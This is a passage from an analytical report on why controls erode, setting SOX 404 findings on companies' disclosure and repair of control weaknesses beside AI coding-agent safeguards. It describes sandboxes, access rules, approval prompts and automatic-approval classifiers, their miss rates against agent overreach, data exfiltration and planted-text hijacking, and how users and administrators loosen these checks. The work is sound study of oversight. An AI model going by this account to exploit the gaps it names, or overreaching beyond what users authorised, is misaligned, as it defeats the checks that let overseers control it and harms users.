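| Change of auditor | 6–9% |

The companies that had given a warning did no better on any of the four outcomes, and usually did worse. The same was true of companies with evidence of deliberate misstatement. Rice and colleagues describe the evidence on SEC sanctions as weaker than the rest. Their explanation for the worse outcomes is that a manager who has disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later to have been unaware of it. Investors who sue must establish intent, as UConn School of Business' *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015) explains, so an earlier admission helps their case.

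This is a serious problem for the outside-check view, but the study includes only companies that had to correct their accounts. It leaves out companies that admitted a weakness, repaired it and never published a large error, which is the outcome disclosure is meant to produce.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 100 companies admit a weakness and 100 others with the same weakness keep quiet. Admission prompts repairs, so only 10 of the honest companies later correct their accounts, compared with 20 of the silent ones. If 30 per cent of chief executives lose their jobs after a correction at an honest company, and 20 per cent at a silent one, three are dismissed at the honest companies and four at the silent ones. Admitting the weakness is therefore safer for a chief executive, but a study of corrections alone would make it look riskier. The example leaves out executives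 who lose their jobs over the admission itself, which may be common, since Coates and Srinivasan report that companies often change managers when they repair their controls.

The higher turnover may also mean that disclosure works. A company that disclosed a weakness and then published wrong accounts had been warned, and its board may have dismissed the managers for leaving the weakness unrepaired. But a manager deciding whether to disclose can't be sure that the repair will succeed, so the risk of dismissal still makes silence more attractive.

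Companies may also keep quiet about control weaknesses for reasons other than penalties. The accounting professor Ege, whose research linked reported weaknesses to later fraud, told the American Accounting Association (2017) that his findings might explain why some companies are reluctant to report them. Managers with something to hide would keep quiet even if reporting a weakness carried no penalty.

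Rice and colleagues want regulators to punish false reports about controls, which they believe existing law allows. They concede that enforcement would be difficult because assessing a control takes much judgement. Relying more on outside auditors would reduce the need for managers to report weaknesses themselves, but would not solve the problem, since auditors were also more likely to lose the client after a weakness was disclosed. The study does not refute the view that outside checks keep controls in place, but outsiders must be able to discover a weakness without depending on people who would suffer from its disclosure.

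### Where the two views part

The same rule fits both explanations, so they differ only over which benefit usually decides whether a control is kept. The table applies the rule to the $20 million loss, using a hypothetical expected penalty of $60,000 a year where outsiders check.

| Company's situation | Cost of control | Losses saved for the company | Expected penalty | Does it keep the control? |
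|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bears the whole loss, no outside check | $200,000 | $400,000 | $0 | Yes |
| Bears 40%, outside check | $200,000 | $160,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| Bears 40%, no outside check | $200,000 | $160,000 | $0 | No |
| Bears 40%, no outside check, cheaper control | $150,000 | $160,000 | $0 | Yes |
| Bears 10%, no outside check, cheaper control | $150,000 | $40,000 | $0 | No |

Supporters of the cost view think most companies are like the company that bears the whole loss. They expect that if regulators remove an outside check, these companies will stop paying for it but keep nearly all the controls, because the controls were worth having anyway. Supporters of the outside-check view think companies keep many controls only because they expect a penalty otherwise, and would drop them once that penalty disappeared. The drift view implies even greater damage, because managers caught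 in the capability trap may also drop controls that save more than they cost.

The SEC's proposal to narrow the attestation requirement would test these two explanations on a large scale. The SEC estimates that 1,596 companies would become exempt, about 60 per cent of those that now need an attestation. It expects any effect on controls to be gradual because auditors tested them recently, and it argues that analysts, journalists and large shareholders would still watch many of these companies. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami who opposes the proposal in its current form, notes that the exempt group would include GE Vernova, which has $144 billion in publicly held shares but has reported separately for less than five years. Studies of earlier exemptions disagree about whether controls got worse.

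The two views also predict different results when a control becomes cheaper. On the cost view, more companies should keep it, even if nobody checks. On the outside-check view, the lower price should have much less effect, because managers give little weight to losses that fall on others or that they have never seen, and would drop even a cheap control if it got in the way and nobody would notice.

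Both sides can cite past spending on section 404. Jenny McCallen and three other accounting professors, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, compared companies on either side of the $75 million line from 2004 to 2015. Those subject to attestation paid about 50 per cent more in audit fees overall. The gap narrowed in 2009 and 2010, when regulators feared that companies were paying less attention to their controls, and widened again from 2011, after regulators began scrutinising auditors' work more closely. Spending seems to have followed scrutiny, as the outside-check view implies. But the professors found no evidence that the extra spending made accounts more reliable, so a supporter of the cost view could argue that companies were right to cut it.

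Approval prompts for AI agents would allow a cleaner test of the two explanations. Suppose a developer whose time costs $100 an hour spends 15 minutes a day answering prompts, which comes to $6,000 over 240 working days. Better software then removes nine tenths of the prompts without letting more harmful actions through, and the cost falls to $600. If teams that nobody inspects used to switch the prompts off and now leave them on, cost was the obstacle. If they still switch them off, and turn them back on only when a customer or insurer asks for proof, they keep the prompts because outsiders check.

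## The case that safeguards built into software will last

In almost every example of an eroding control, a person got tired, fell behind or talked themselves into an exception, and code does none of these things. A rule that keeps an agent out of the payroll applies to the agent's ten-thousandth action exactly as it did to the first. It takes nobody's time, so a manager who needs more output gains little by dropping it, and the capability trap never starts. The software can also record every decision. Because another thousand checks cost almost nothing, the rule is worth keeping even if it prevents only small losses. On this view, the spending limit on a bank card, which works just as well at the end of a busy shift, is a better guide to agent safeguards than the long record of neglected second signatures.

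### How the main designs work

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, whatever it tries to do. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands inside a sandbox that the computer's operating system enforces. By default, the agent can change files only in the project folder and has no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A separate approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask, for example before it leaves the sandbox. A developer can therefore turn off every approval prompt and still keep the sandbox.

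Access rules work differently, because the software checks each action against a list before running it. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, and Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, both let users allow or deny actions in advance. Deny rules take priority in both. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* explains that Copilot CLI's deny rules hold even if the user has allowed everything else.

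Permission for a session is partly a rule and partly a prompt. When Copilot CLI asks to run a command, the user can approve it once or approve that tool until the session ends. In GitHub's example, the agent asks to delete one file and the user approves the tool for the session. The agent can then delete any other file with the same command without asking. Users can also save an approval for a whole project, which carries it over into later sessions.

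In the newest design, automatic approval, a classifier answers most approval prompts. The classifier is an AI model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps. Reading and searching files needs no approval, and neither do edits inside the project, which the developer can review afterwards. Most other actions go to the classifier. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and its second stage reasons at more length about whatever the first flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. A person takes over after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

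Codex has a similar reviewer, Auto-review, which handles only the requests that would otherwise go to a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720. Copilot CLI also has an "assisted" setting in which a language model approves requests it classifies as safe, but GitHub's guide gives no approval or error rates.

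### How automatic approval compares with people

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published error rates. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that each system let through.

| System | Test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company | 5.7% |
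| Claude Code auto mode | Attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | 7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial cases of planted text hijacking the agent | 0.7% |

The systems rarely interfere with users' work. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, and Auto-review approved about 99 per cent of the requests it received. The 17 per cent figure is the most realistic error rate because it comes from real sessions, but it represents only about nine missed actions in a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

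These rates look poor compared with a careful reviewer's, but good compared with a typical reviewer's. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence of careless review. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so combining the two would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

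The study also provides some direct evidence that attention fades. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Part of that drop may be because people who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach 50.

Anthropic sells the product it was testing. The testers were working on projects that weren't their own and had nothing to lose if they approved a bad command. Developers guarding their own systems would presumably do better, but they would have to do much better to change the result, because the testers let through almost eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did. Automatic approval encourages people to leave agents running for longer, which gives the agents more chances to do harm, but those chances would have to increase nearly eightfold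 to cancel the benefit. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 per cent more batches of code for review.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence, because users chose between manual approval and auto mode themselves, and the two groups may have been doing different work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

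### What happened when users wrote the rules

Automatic approval leaves the decision to a model that the user didn't train and may not understand. In *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems for setting a user's own permissions, along with five commercial agents, and found sizeable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. An obvious remedy is to let users write a few simple rules in advance and have software enforce them.

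*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this remedy in a preregistered trial, meaning that Yan registered the methods before collecting the data. The main analysis covers 113 American adults from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass that nobody had requested or reading the user's private messages.

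One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let eight routine actions through and sent ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Case by case | Automatic review | Own rules |
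|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than the case-by-case group after statistical adjustment (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automatic-review group, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Late in the trial, Yan added participants to the rules group only, but the result was similar among the 94 people recruited before then. Writing rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the minutes spent setting them up.

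Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, leaving those decisions until a prompt appeared. These rules produced prompts for 199 of the group's 245 cases of overreach, and participants approved 133 of them. Another 15 cases ran automatically under "allow" rules. The "never" rules blocked all 31 actions they covered. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would have stopped every case of overreach without interfering with the day's tasks.

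Choosing "ask" can't be the whole explanation, because the case-by-case group saw a prompt for every action and refused a larger share. If the rule writers had approved prompts at that group's rate, they would have blocked about 61 per cent of overreach, slightly more than the case-by-case group did. Some of the difference may come from selection, since the strictest participants had used "never" and so saw fewer prompts. But even if the rule writers had seen all 245 actions as prompts and refused every one that their rules had settled, they would still have approved 133, or 54 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the case-by-case group. Yan could not establish why they were more lenient. People who have set rules may assume that any request that reaches them has already passed some check, though the trial didn't test this.

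The result counts against the idea that software makes a user's caution permanent, but it is weaker evidence about software limits in general. The code enforced every "never" rule, but people seldom wrote one. The trial didn't test automatic refusal, because the model in the second group passed every doubtful action to a person. It also lasted about 11 minutes and put no real money or data at risk, so it can't show how people would revise their rules after a month of prompts.

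### Repairing the prompt

If people choose to keep deciding case by case, a better approval prompt might help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) starts with a request that looks harmless on its own. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a report, but the prompt doesn't show that the report contains the full invoices. The recipient and the type of action are both permitted, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by connecting the request with what the agent did earlier.

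The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four versions of the prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
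| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Arranging that information around the consequence may have helped further, but the 95 per cent interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis, and they warn that reviewers may grow careless when harmful requests are rare, as such requests usually are outside an experiment.

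The better prompt takes twice as long to answer as the short one, which would add about 17 minutes a day for a developer who sees 60 prompts. Production pressure would therefore work against the improved prompt even more than against the one it replaces. The same researchers also let their monitoring software block actions without human involvement. Harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 test runs with one agent and from 58 to 7 with another, and each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks. In these runs, the software had a complete record of the agents' steps. When parts of the record were missing, blocking disrupted harmless tasks much more.

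### How software limits weaken

Every software limit has an owner who can widen it. Codex, Claude Code and Copilot CLI each have a setting that removes most or all of the checks, and Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in that mode. GitHub warns users never to create a shortcut that turns that mode on every time. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI say users move to full access because they get frustrated when they keep hitting the sandbox's limits. A software limit does take up people's time when it blocks something they need, so the capability trap can still start.

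Organisations can respond by letting administrators control the settings instead of users. Administrators can block the most permissive settings in the business versions of Copilot CLI, and OpenAI uses central settings to keep Codex inside its sandbox. The decision is then made by someone who isn't facing the deadline. But administrators hear from every team that a limit obstructs and from nobody when a limit is too loose, so all the requests they get are to loosen limits.

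Exceptions accumulate for a similar reason, since each one spares the user a prompt that would return if the exception were removed. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule to pre-approve commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any command through. This looks like the drift that Rasmussen described, except that each step is recorded in a settings file. Software can limit this drift. Auto mode, for example, ignores the broadest rules while it is on, but they apply again as soon as the user leaves it. Approvals that expire with the session avoid this problem, but users see more prompts.

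A limit can also work exactly as written but stop being useful because the agent has changed. How much this matters depends on how the rule treats things its writer didn't foresee. A rule that lists what the agent may do blocks a new tool until someone adds it, which causes delay, while a rule that lists only what the agent may not do lets the tool run freely until someone notices. Anthropic calls sandboxes "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. Software can sort new tools into categories automatically, but not yet reliably. Yan's classifier did this using the tools' names and descriptions, and simulated bans on whole categories failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools they should have covered.

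Automatic approvers also make mistakes that more attention wouldn't fix. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but treated a vague instruction from the user as permission. The text of a command also doesn't always reveal its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clean-up command that removes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. The paper's system runs each command in a copy of the workspace with no network connection, shows the results to a separate AI reviewer, and undoes the command if the reviewer objects. On one set of test tasks, harm occurred in 6.7 per cent of cases with this system, against 14.8 to 21.2 per cent with six existing ones. One of the six was auto mode, but with a different model as its classifier, so the comparison doesn't measure the error rate of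 Anthropic's product. The method also can't undo an action that has already affected the outside world, such as sending an email.

The developers don't present automatic approval as a guarantee. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review approved some commands it should have refused. If the reviewer fails to return a verdict, though, neither company's system runs the action, which is the safer choice.

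### How far the older record applies

The older record applies most directly to approval prompts and human review of output, because both depend on a person's attention, as a second signature does. It also applies to the people who own software limits, who can widen a limit under pressure even though their tiredness can't weaken it. If the resulting harm would fall mostly on customers or strangers, the company has the same weak reason to refuse as one that bears 40 per cent of a loss. Even the advantage of a complete log depends on someone's choice, since OpenAI ships Codex with log export turned off.

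Agent safeguards differ from financial controls most in how they can be tested. A company that repairs an access rule can test it against a thousand forbidden actions the same afternoon, rather than waiting for the quarter to close, and repeat the test every night. A failed repair should therefore be much easier to discover, provided someone runs the test. But the results go out of date sooner. Anthropic measured the 17 per cent miss rate with one model as the classifier and has since made a newer one the default, so the current rate may already be higher or lower.

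A supplier can also change a safeguard for all its customers at once. Auto mode went from a research preview in March 2026 to the default on most Claude Code plans in August, and it is now the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. One correction to its classifier can reach all of those users without any effort from them, which a campaign to improve second signatures could not do. But those users are also all exposed to the same classifier errors, whereas careless human reviewers make different mistakes from one another. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law still start in manual mode, so legal duties can affect the choice of safeguard even when the supplier considers the automatic one safer.

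Software therefore reduces the number of human decisions a safeguard depends on, from hundreds a day to perhaps a few a month, but a mistake in any one of them can do more harm. A tired developer who approves one bad command endangers one project, while an administrator who widens an access rule to meet a deadline exposes everything the agents under that rule can reach until somebody remembers to narrow it again.

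## How often companies fix the weaknesses they report

Larger American public companies have reported on their financial controls every year since 2004, and smaller ones since 2007, so researchers can follow a company with a known weakness from one annual report to the next. The larger companies fixed most of their disclosed weaknesses within about two years, although some of the fixes later failed. Smaller companies have a much worse record, and they file most of the adverse reports.

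### The first companies to report

*Audit Committees, Boards of Directors and Remediation of Material Weaknesses* (Goh, 2009) followed 208 larger companies that disclosed at least one material weakness between July 2003 and December 2004, around the time section 404 took effect for companies of their size. A company counted as repaired once its outside auditor reported that its controls were effective. In the first year of section 404, 76 companies (37 per cent) received such a report, and another 73 (35 per cent) had one by the second year. The remaining 59 (28 per cent) had a material weakness at the second report.

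The first-year figure is a poor measure of how quickly companies fix weaknesses, because some had more than a year to make repairs before that report and others had only weeks. The change between the two reports is a better measure. Of the 127 companies that still had a weakness at the first report, 73 (57 per cent) had none a year later.

Goh's method could make the 28 per cent too high or too low. It may be too high because Goh counted a company as unrepaired if it had fixed every original weakness but then reported a new one. Five of the 59 had received a clean first report, followed by an adverse second one. The figure may be too low because Goh dropped 116 companies that had deregistered their shares, filed late or produced no second report. Companies deregister for many reasons, including takeovers, but a company that can't file its accounts on time probably hasn't repaired its controls.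 The unrepaired share would be 54 per cent if none of the 116 had repaired their controls and 18 per cent if all of them had.

Goh also compared companies that repaired their controls quickly with those that repaired them slowly or not at all. The table gives the results as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Each row holds the other characteristics constant.

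| Characteristic | Odds of a faster repair |
|---|---|
| At least one severe weakness | 89% lower |
| Foreign operations | 69% lower |
| New, experienced finance chief within a year | 2.4 times as high |
| One more member on the audit committee | 1.8 times as high |
| Return on assets 10 percentage points higher | 1.6 times as high |
| Share of independent directors (outside the audit committee) 10 points higher | 1.2 times as high |

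Companies were much less likely to repair severe weaknesses. Goh called a weakness severe if it affected the company's reporting as a whole, as when senior managers override controls or the accounting staff are inadequate. Three narrower weaknesses together also counted as severe. If a company with one narrow weakness had a 95 per cent chance of repairing it by the second report, a similar company with a severe weakness would have about a 67 per cent chance. Three quarters of the companies in the study had a severe weakness.

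Companies also repaired their controls faster when more members of the audit committee had run a business or supervised finance staff, but members who had worked as accountants made no detectable difference. Goh's explanation is that getting repairs done takes supervisory skill more than technical knowledge. The effort to repair controls might instead have led companies to improve their boards. But Goh found that boards had improved by similar amounts at companies that made repairs quickly and companies that made them slowly, so this probably isn't the main explanation.

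### Repairs that did not hold

Goh stopped following companies after the second report, so the study can't show whether the repairs lasted. Imdieke looked at 1,606 cases in which a company reported a material weakness between 2004 and 2013 and then declared its controls effective. By his broadest measure, 297 of these repairs (18.5 per cent) failed.

Stricter definitions lower that rate. When Imdieke counted only restatements that covered the year of the repair, and not just the three years after it, he found 165 failures in 1,474 repairs, or 11 per cent. When he counted only restatements whose cause matched the original weakness, he found 109 in 1,418, or 8 per cent. The 8 per cent figure is the best evidence of how often the same control was still broken, but it must miss some cases. If one employee can both enter and approve payments, the resulting error could appear almost anywhere in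 the accounts, so nobody could confidently match it to the weakness.

All three rates are probably too low for the later years. Restatements came an average of 2.3 years after the year they called into question, and Imdieke's restatement data end in March 2015. For many repairs from 2012 and 2013, that was too early for a restatement to reveal a failure.

To find out what distinguishes repairs that last, Imdieke paired 264 repairs that failed with 264 that succeeded, from the same year and industry, at companies of similar size with weaknesses of similar severity. Repairs were 10.3 percentage points less likely to fail at companies that waited until their next annual report to declare the weakness fixed than at those that declared it sooner. He also sorted remedies into three kinds: outside help (such as consultants), internal investment (such as staff, training or new systems), and better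 procedures or reviews. Repairs that combined more than one kind were 15.8 points less likely to fail than those that relied on only one.

Imdieke selected this sample so that half the repairs in it had failed, so the differences don't apply directly to ordinary repairs. If his 264 successes are typical of successful repairs, about 16 per cent of the repairs that companies declared in the next annual report failed, compared with 24 per cent of those they declared earlier. About 15 per cent of repairs that combined several kinds of action failed, compared with 24 per cent of the rest. These estimates are approximate because the matched successes came from larger companies and involved more severe weaknesses than the successes he left out.

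Waiting leaves time for tests. At companies that need an attestation, it also means an auditor examines the control before the company declares the weakness fixed. Imdieke acknowledges that he can't fully separate the value of the extra time from that of the audit.

Companies whose repairs held were also more likely to have trained staff (31 per cent against 22 per cent) and to have strengthened their reviews (40 per cent against 25 per cent). Hiring consultants made no clear difference. Companies whose repairs did not hold were about twice as likely to have relied on internal investment alone (mostly changes in staff), though few companies in either group did this.

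The published version of this work, *The Role of Timing and Management's Remediation Actions in Preventing Failed Remediation* (Imdieke, 2022), confirmed that repairs fail less often when companies take longer and do more. The new sample covered filings from 2004 to 2018, according to Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business, and repairs declared complete in less than a year were significantly more likely to fail. Turnover among managers and directors was also higher at companies whose repairs failed, so declaring a weakness fixed too early carries some personal risk for them.

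In his dissertation, Imdieke inferred that managers' commitment matters more to a repair than its difficulty, because neither the severity nor the number of weaknesses predicted failure under his broad definition of it. But under both of his narrower definitions, companies with more weaknesses were more likely to fail at the repair. This weakens his conclusion and suggests that difficulty does matter, and that the broad definition included too many unrelated restatements to show the effect.

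Multiplying the two studies' results gives a rough estimate of how often companies repair weaknesses and keep them repaired. About 72 per cent of Goh's companies had a clean report within two years, and 81.5 per cent of Imdieke's repairs had no later restatement, which gives 58 per cent. This assumes that both groups had the same failure rate, although Goh studied larger companies in the first years of the system and Imdieke included small ones over a decade. The estimate depends even more on the definitions used. It rises to 66 per cent with the 8 per cent failure rate. It falls to 37 per cent with the 18.5 per cent rate if all 116 of Goh's missing companies are treated as unrepaired.

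### Why most adverse reports come from the same companies

More recent figures look much worse. *Trends in Public Company Material Weaknesses*, an analysis of filings from 2020 to 2024 by the accounting firm Moss Adams, found that over 60 per cent of adverse reports came from repeat filers, and nearly 70 per cent in 2023 and 2024. *SOX 404 disclosures*, published by Ideagen, a software company that maintains a database of these filings, put the share at 76 per cent of adverse management reports in 2025, the highest in twenty years.

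Repeats can make up a high share of reports even when most companies fix their weaknesses quickly, so it doesn't follow that three quarters of companies fail to repair their controls within a year. Suppose that 100 companies report a weakness for the first time each year. Eighty of them fix it before the next report, and the other 20 each have a 90 per cent chance of still having it every year after that. Of those 20, 18 are still reporting it one year later, about 16 the year after, and so on. Eventually, each year's reports include 100 first-time reports and 180 repeats (18 ÷ 0.1). Repeats are then 64 per cent of all reports, even though 82 of every 100 first-time reporters have fixed the weakness a year later.

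KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2026) shows the same effect in real filings. Of 740 companies that reported a material weakness between 2021 and 2025, only 269 (36 per cent) did so in more than one year. Those 269 filed about 60 per cent of all the reports, counting one report per company per year. The 36 per cent understates persistence, because a company that first reported in 2025 could not appear twice, and one that reported in 2021 might already have been reporting for years.

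The share of repeats therefore can't show how quickly companies fix their weaknesses. Measuring that requires following companies with an adverse report from one year to the next, which Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2023) makes possible. The table shows what happened in the 2022 financial year to the companies with an adverse report for 2021. The last column leaves out shell companies, most of which exist only to raise money and buy another business. Their number grew sharply in 2021, and many had made the same errors in accounting for their own securities.

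| Outcome in 2022 | All companies | Without shell companies |
|---|---|---|
| Controls effective | 248 (15%) | 224 (16%) |
| Adverse again | 1,063 (63%) | 954 (68%) |
| No report on controls | 367 (22%) | 224 (16%) |

Only 248 of the 1,678 companies (15 per cent) had effective controls a year later. In the invented example, 100 of the 280 companies reporting in any year (36 per cent) would have effective controls by the next, so real companies are considerably slower. Most of the companies new to the adverse list in 2021 also failed to recover within a year. There were about 665 of them, so even if they had accounted for all 248 recoveries, only 37 per cent would have recovered, less than half the rate for new reporters in the example.

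Among the companies that filed again, 19 per cent had repaired their controls, compared with 57 per cent of Goh's companies between their first and second reports. Size probably explains much of this gap. Audit Analytics classed 1,428 of the 1,740 companies with adverse reports in 2022 as non-accelerated filers, the smallest of the SEC's size classes. That year, 38 per cent of non-accelerated filers had ineffective controls, against 5.8 per cent of the largest companies. In 2025, Ideagen put the rates at 37.3 and 3.8 per cent. Most of the smallest companies also have no auditor attestation, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of having no outside check.

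Fewer companies now file adverse reports, but not necessarily because they have repaired their controls. By Moss Adams' count, the share fell from over 26 per cent in 2021 to just over 15 per cent in 2024, and the firm suggests that companies are increasingly addressing their weaknesses. Ideagen instead attributes the decline to newer companies that stopped filing, and about a third of it to shell companies. Of the companies that left the adverse list in 2022, 60 per cent did so by filing no report, which supports Ideagen's explanation.

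A few companies have reported weaknesses for much longer. In January 2019 the SEC settled with four companies that had failed to maintain effective controls for seven to ten years in a row, JD Supra reports. Some took years to fix the weaknesses even after SEC staff contacted them.

### Inability, choice or pressure

A company may leave a weakness open because it lacks the money or skilled staff to fix it, because its managers have decided that the repair costs more than it is worth to them, or because they intend to fix it but keep putting it off under production pressure. Most of the available evidence fits more than one of these explanations.

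Companies mostly say they lack the people or skills that good controls require. In 2025, 83.6 per cent of adverse management reports cited too few accounting staff or too little training, according to Ideagen. In 2022, 58 per cent of adverse reports mentioned problems with segregation of duties. A company with two people in its accounts department will struggle to stop either of them from both entering and approving payments, and the obvious fix is to hire a third. Larger companies are also short of accountants. In KPMG's sample, only 7 per cent of annual reports disclosed a material weakness, but the share of these that cited a lack of accounting staff or expertise rose from 59 to 73 per cent in a year. KPMG partly attributes this to fewer students graduating in accounting and more accountants retiring.

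But a company that can't afford another accountant and one that would rather spend the money on a salesperson would both report, in much the same words, that they have too few accounting staff.

Evidence on profits doesn't show which of the three explanations is right either. Goh found that profitable companies repaired weaknesses sooner. *The impact of Sarbanes-Oxley on internal control remediation*, which followed weaknesses from companies' 2004 reports into their 2005 ones, found the same, and also found that larger companies were more likely to repair them. All three explanations predict the finding about profits, because a profitable company can pay for the repair, has more value to protect and probably puts its staff under less strain. The drift view implied that many weaknesses would still be open after a year and that companies under the most strain would be the slowest to fix them.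 Both predictions have held up, if low profits are a fair sign of strain, but they would also hold if production pressure had no effect and poorer companies couldn't afford repairs.

The results on boards are somewhat more informative because they suggest that managers often have some choice about how quickly to fix a weakness. Companies with independent boards tended to make repairs faster. If managers were simply unable to make the repairs, an independent board could do little to speed them up, because pressing managers harder doesn't create money or skills. Goh also assumes that managers have some choice, arguing that they may be unwilling to take time and money away from the main business to spend on controls. The evidence is still only a correlation, and companies with good boards may also have better managers.

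Companies that did not fix their weaknesses later faced larger increases in audit fees and borrowing costs, lower credit ratings and more auditor resignations, according to research by Hammersley, Myers and Zhou (2012), cited by Imdieke. This counts against the idea that leaving a weakness open usually saves money, but the weakness may not have caused the extra cost. A company in financial trouble may face higher interest rates and also be unable to pay for repairs. Official penalties have been modest, with the four companies that settled with the SEC in 2019 paying between $35,000 and $200,000 each. Even the largest fine, spread over seven years, comes to less than $29,000 a year, which is less than an accountant's salary.

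Pressure can also make companies declare a repair too soon. *Corporate ownership characteristics and timeliness of remediation of internal control weaknesses* studied 695 companies that were reporting weaknesses for the first time and found that who owned a company's shares influenced how promptly it made repairs. In research that Imdieke cites, companies with strong institutional shareholders, such as pension funds, declared repairs sooner. But in his own data, repairs were more likely to fail at companies with more institutional ownership and at companies with heavy debts. Imdieke suggests that managers who badly need to restore confidence may declare success prematurely. If so, some of the faster repairs that other studies credit to good owners and boards were only faster announcements, because those studies counted a company as repaired once it had a clean report.

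Bedard, Hoitash and colleagues (2012), in *Material weakness remediation and earnings quality*, followed specific types of weakness instead of asking whether a company had fixed everything. Repair rates differed by type, and so did how much repair depended on a company's resources or the quality of its governance. A single explanation is therefore unlikely to fit every weakness, and a company that counts as unrepaired in Goh's study may have fixed most of what was wrong. Weaknesses of any type that stayed open for two years were associated with an increase in abnormal accruals, which are gaps between profit and cash flow that a company's ordinary business doesn't explain. Researchers treat these gaps as a sign of unreliable accounts.

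Of the weaknesses companies report, those in computer systems most resemble the faults that could affect an AI agent's access limits. In KPMG's sample, the share of reports that mentioned them rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 58 per cent in 2025. Part of the increase may reflect closer scrutiny, because KPMG notes that the number of systems under review has also grown. Most of the companies with these weaknesses had trouble managing access. Employees had rights they shouldn't have had, former employees kept theirs, and nobody properly reviewed the list of users. Software enforced these limits, but the companies failed to keep them up to date. Access controls often need repair, but KPMG doesn't say how long the faults last, so its figures don't show whether these controls are harder to repair than others.

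To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to change one cause while the others stayed the same. If companies began repairs once a grant paid for extra staff, lack of money was the obstacle. If they began only when an outsider started to check, on the same budget, they could have made the repairs all along. Production pressure would be the better explanation if repairs stalled in busy periods and resumed afterwards, with no change in money or outside checks.

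### Weaknesses that never reach a report

All these repair rates leave out the weaknesses that companies never disclose. Rice and Weber studied companies that had misstated their accounts because of weak controls, and found that only 32.4 per cent had reported a weakness at the time. The share fell from about 34 per cent in 2004 to less than 15 per cent in 2009, according to Imdieke's summary of their results.

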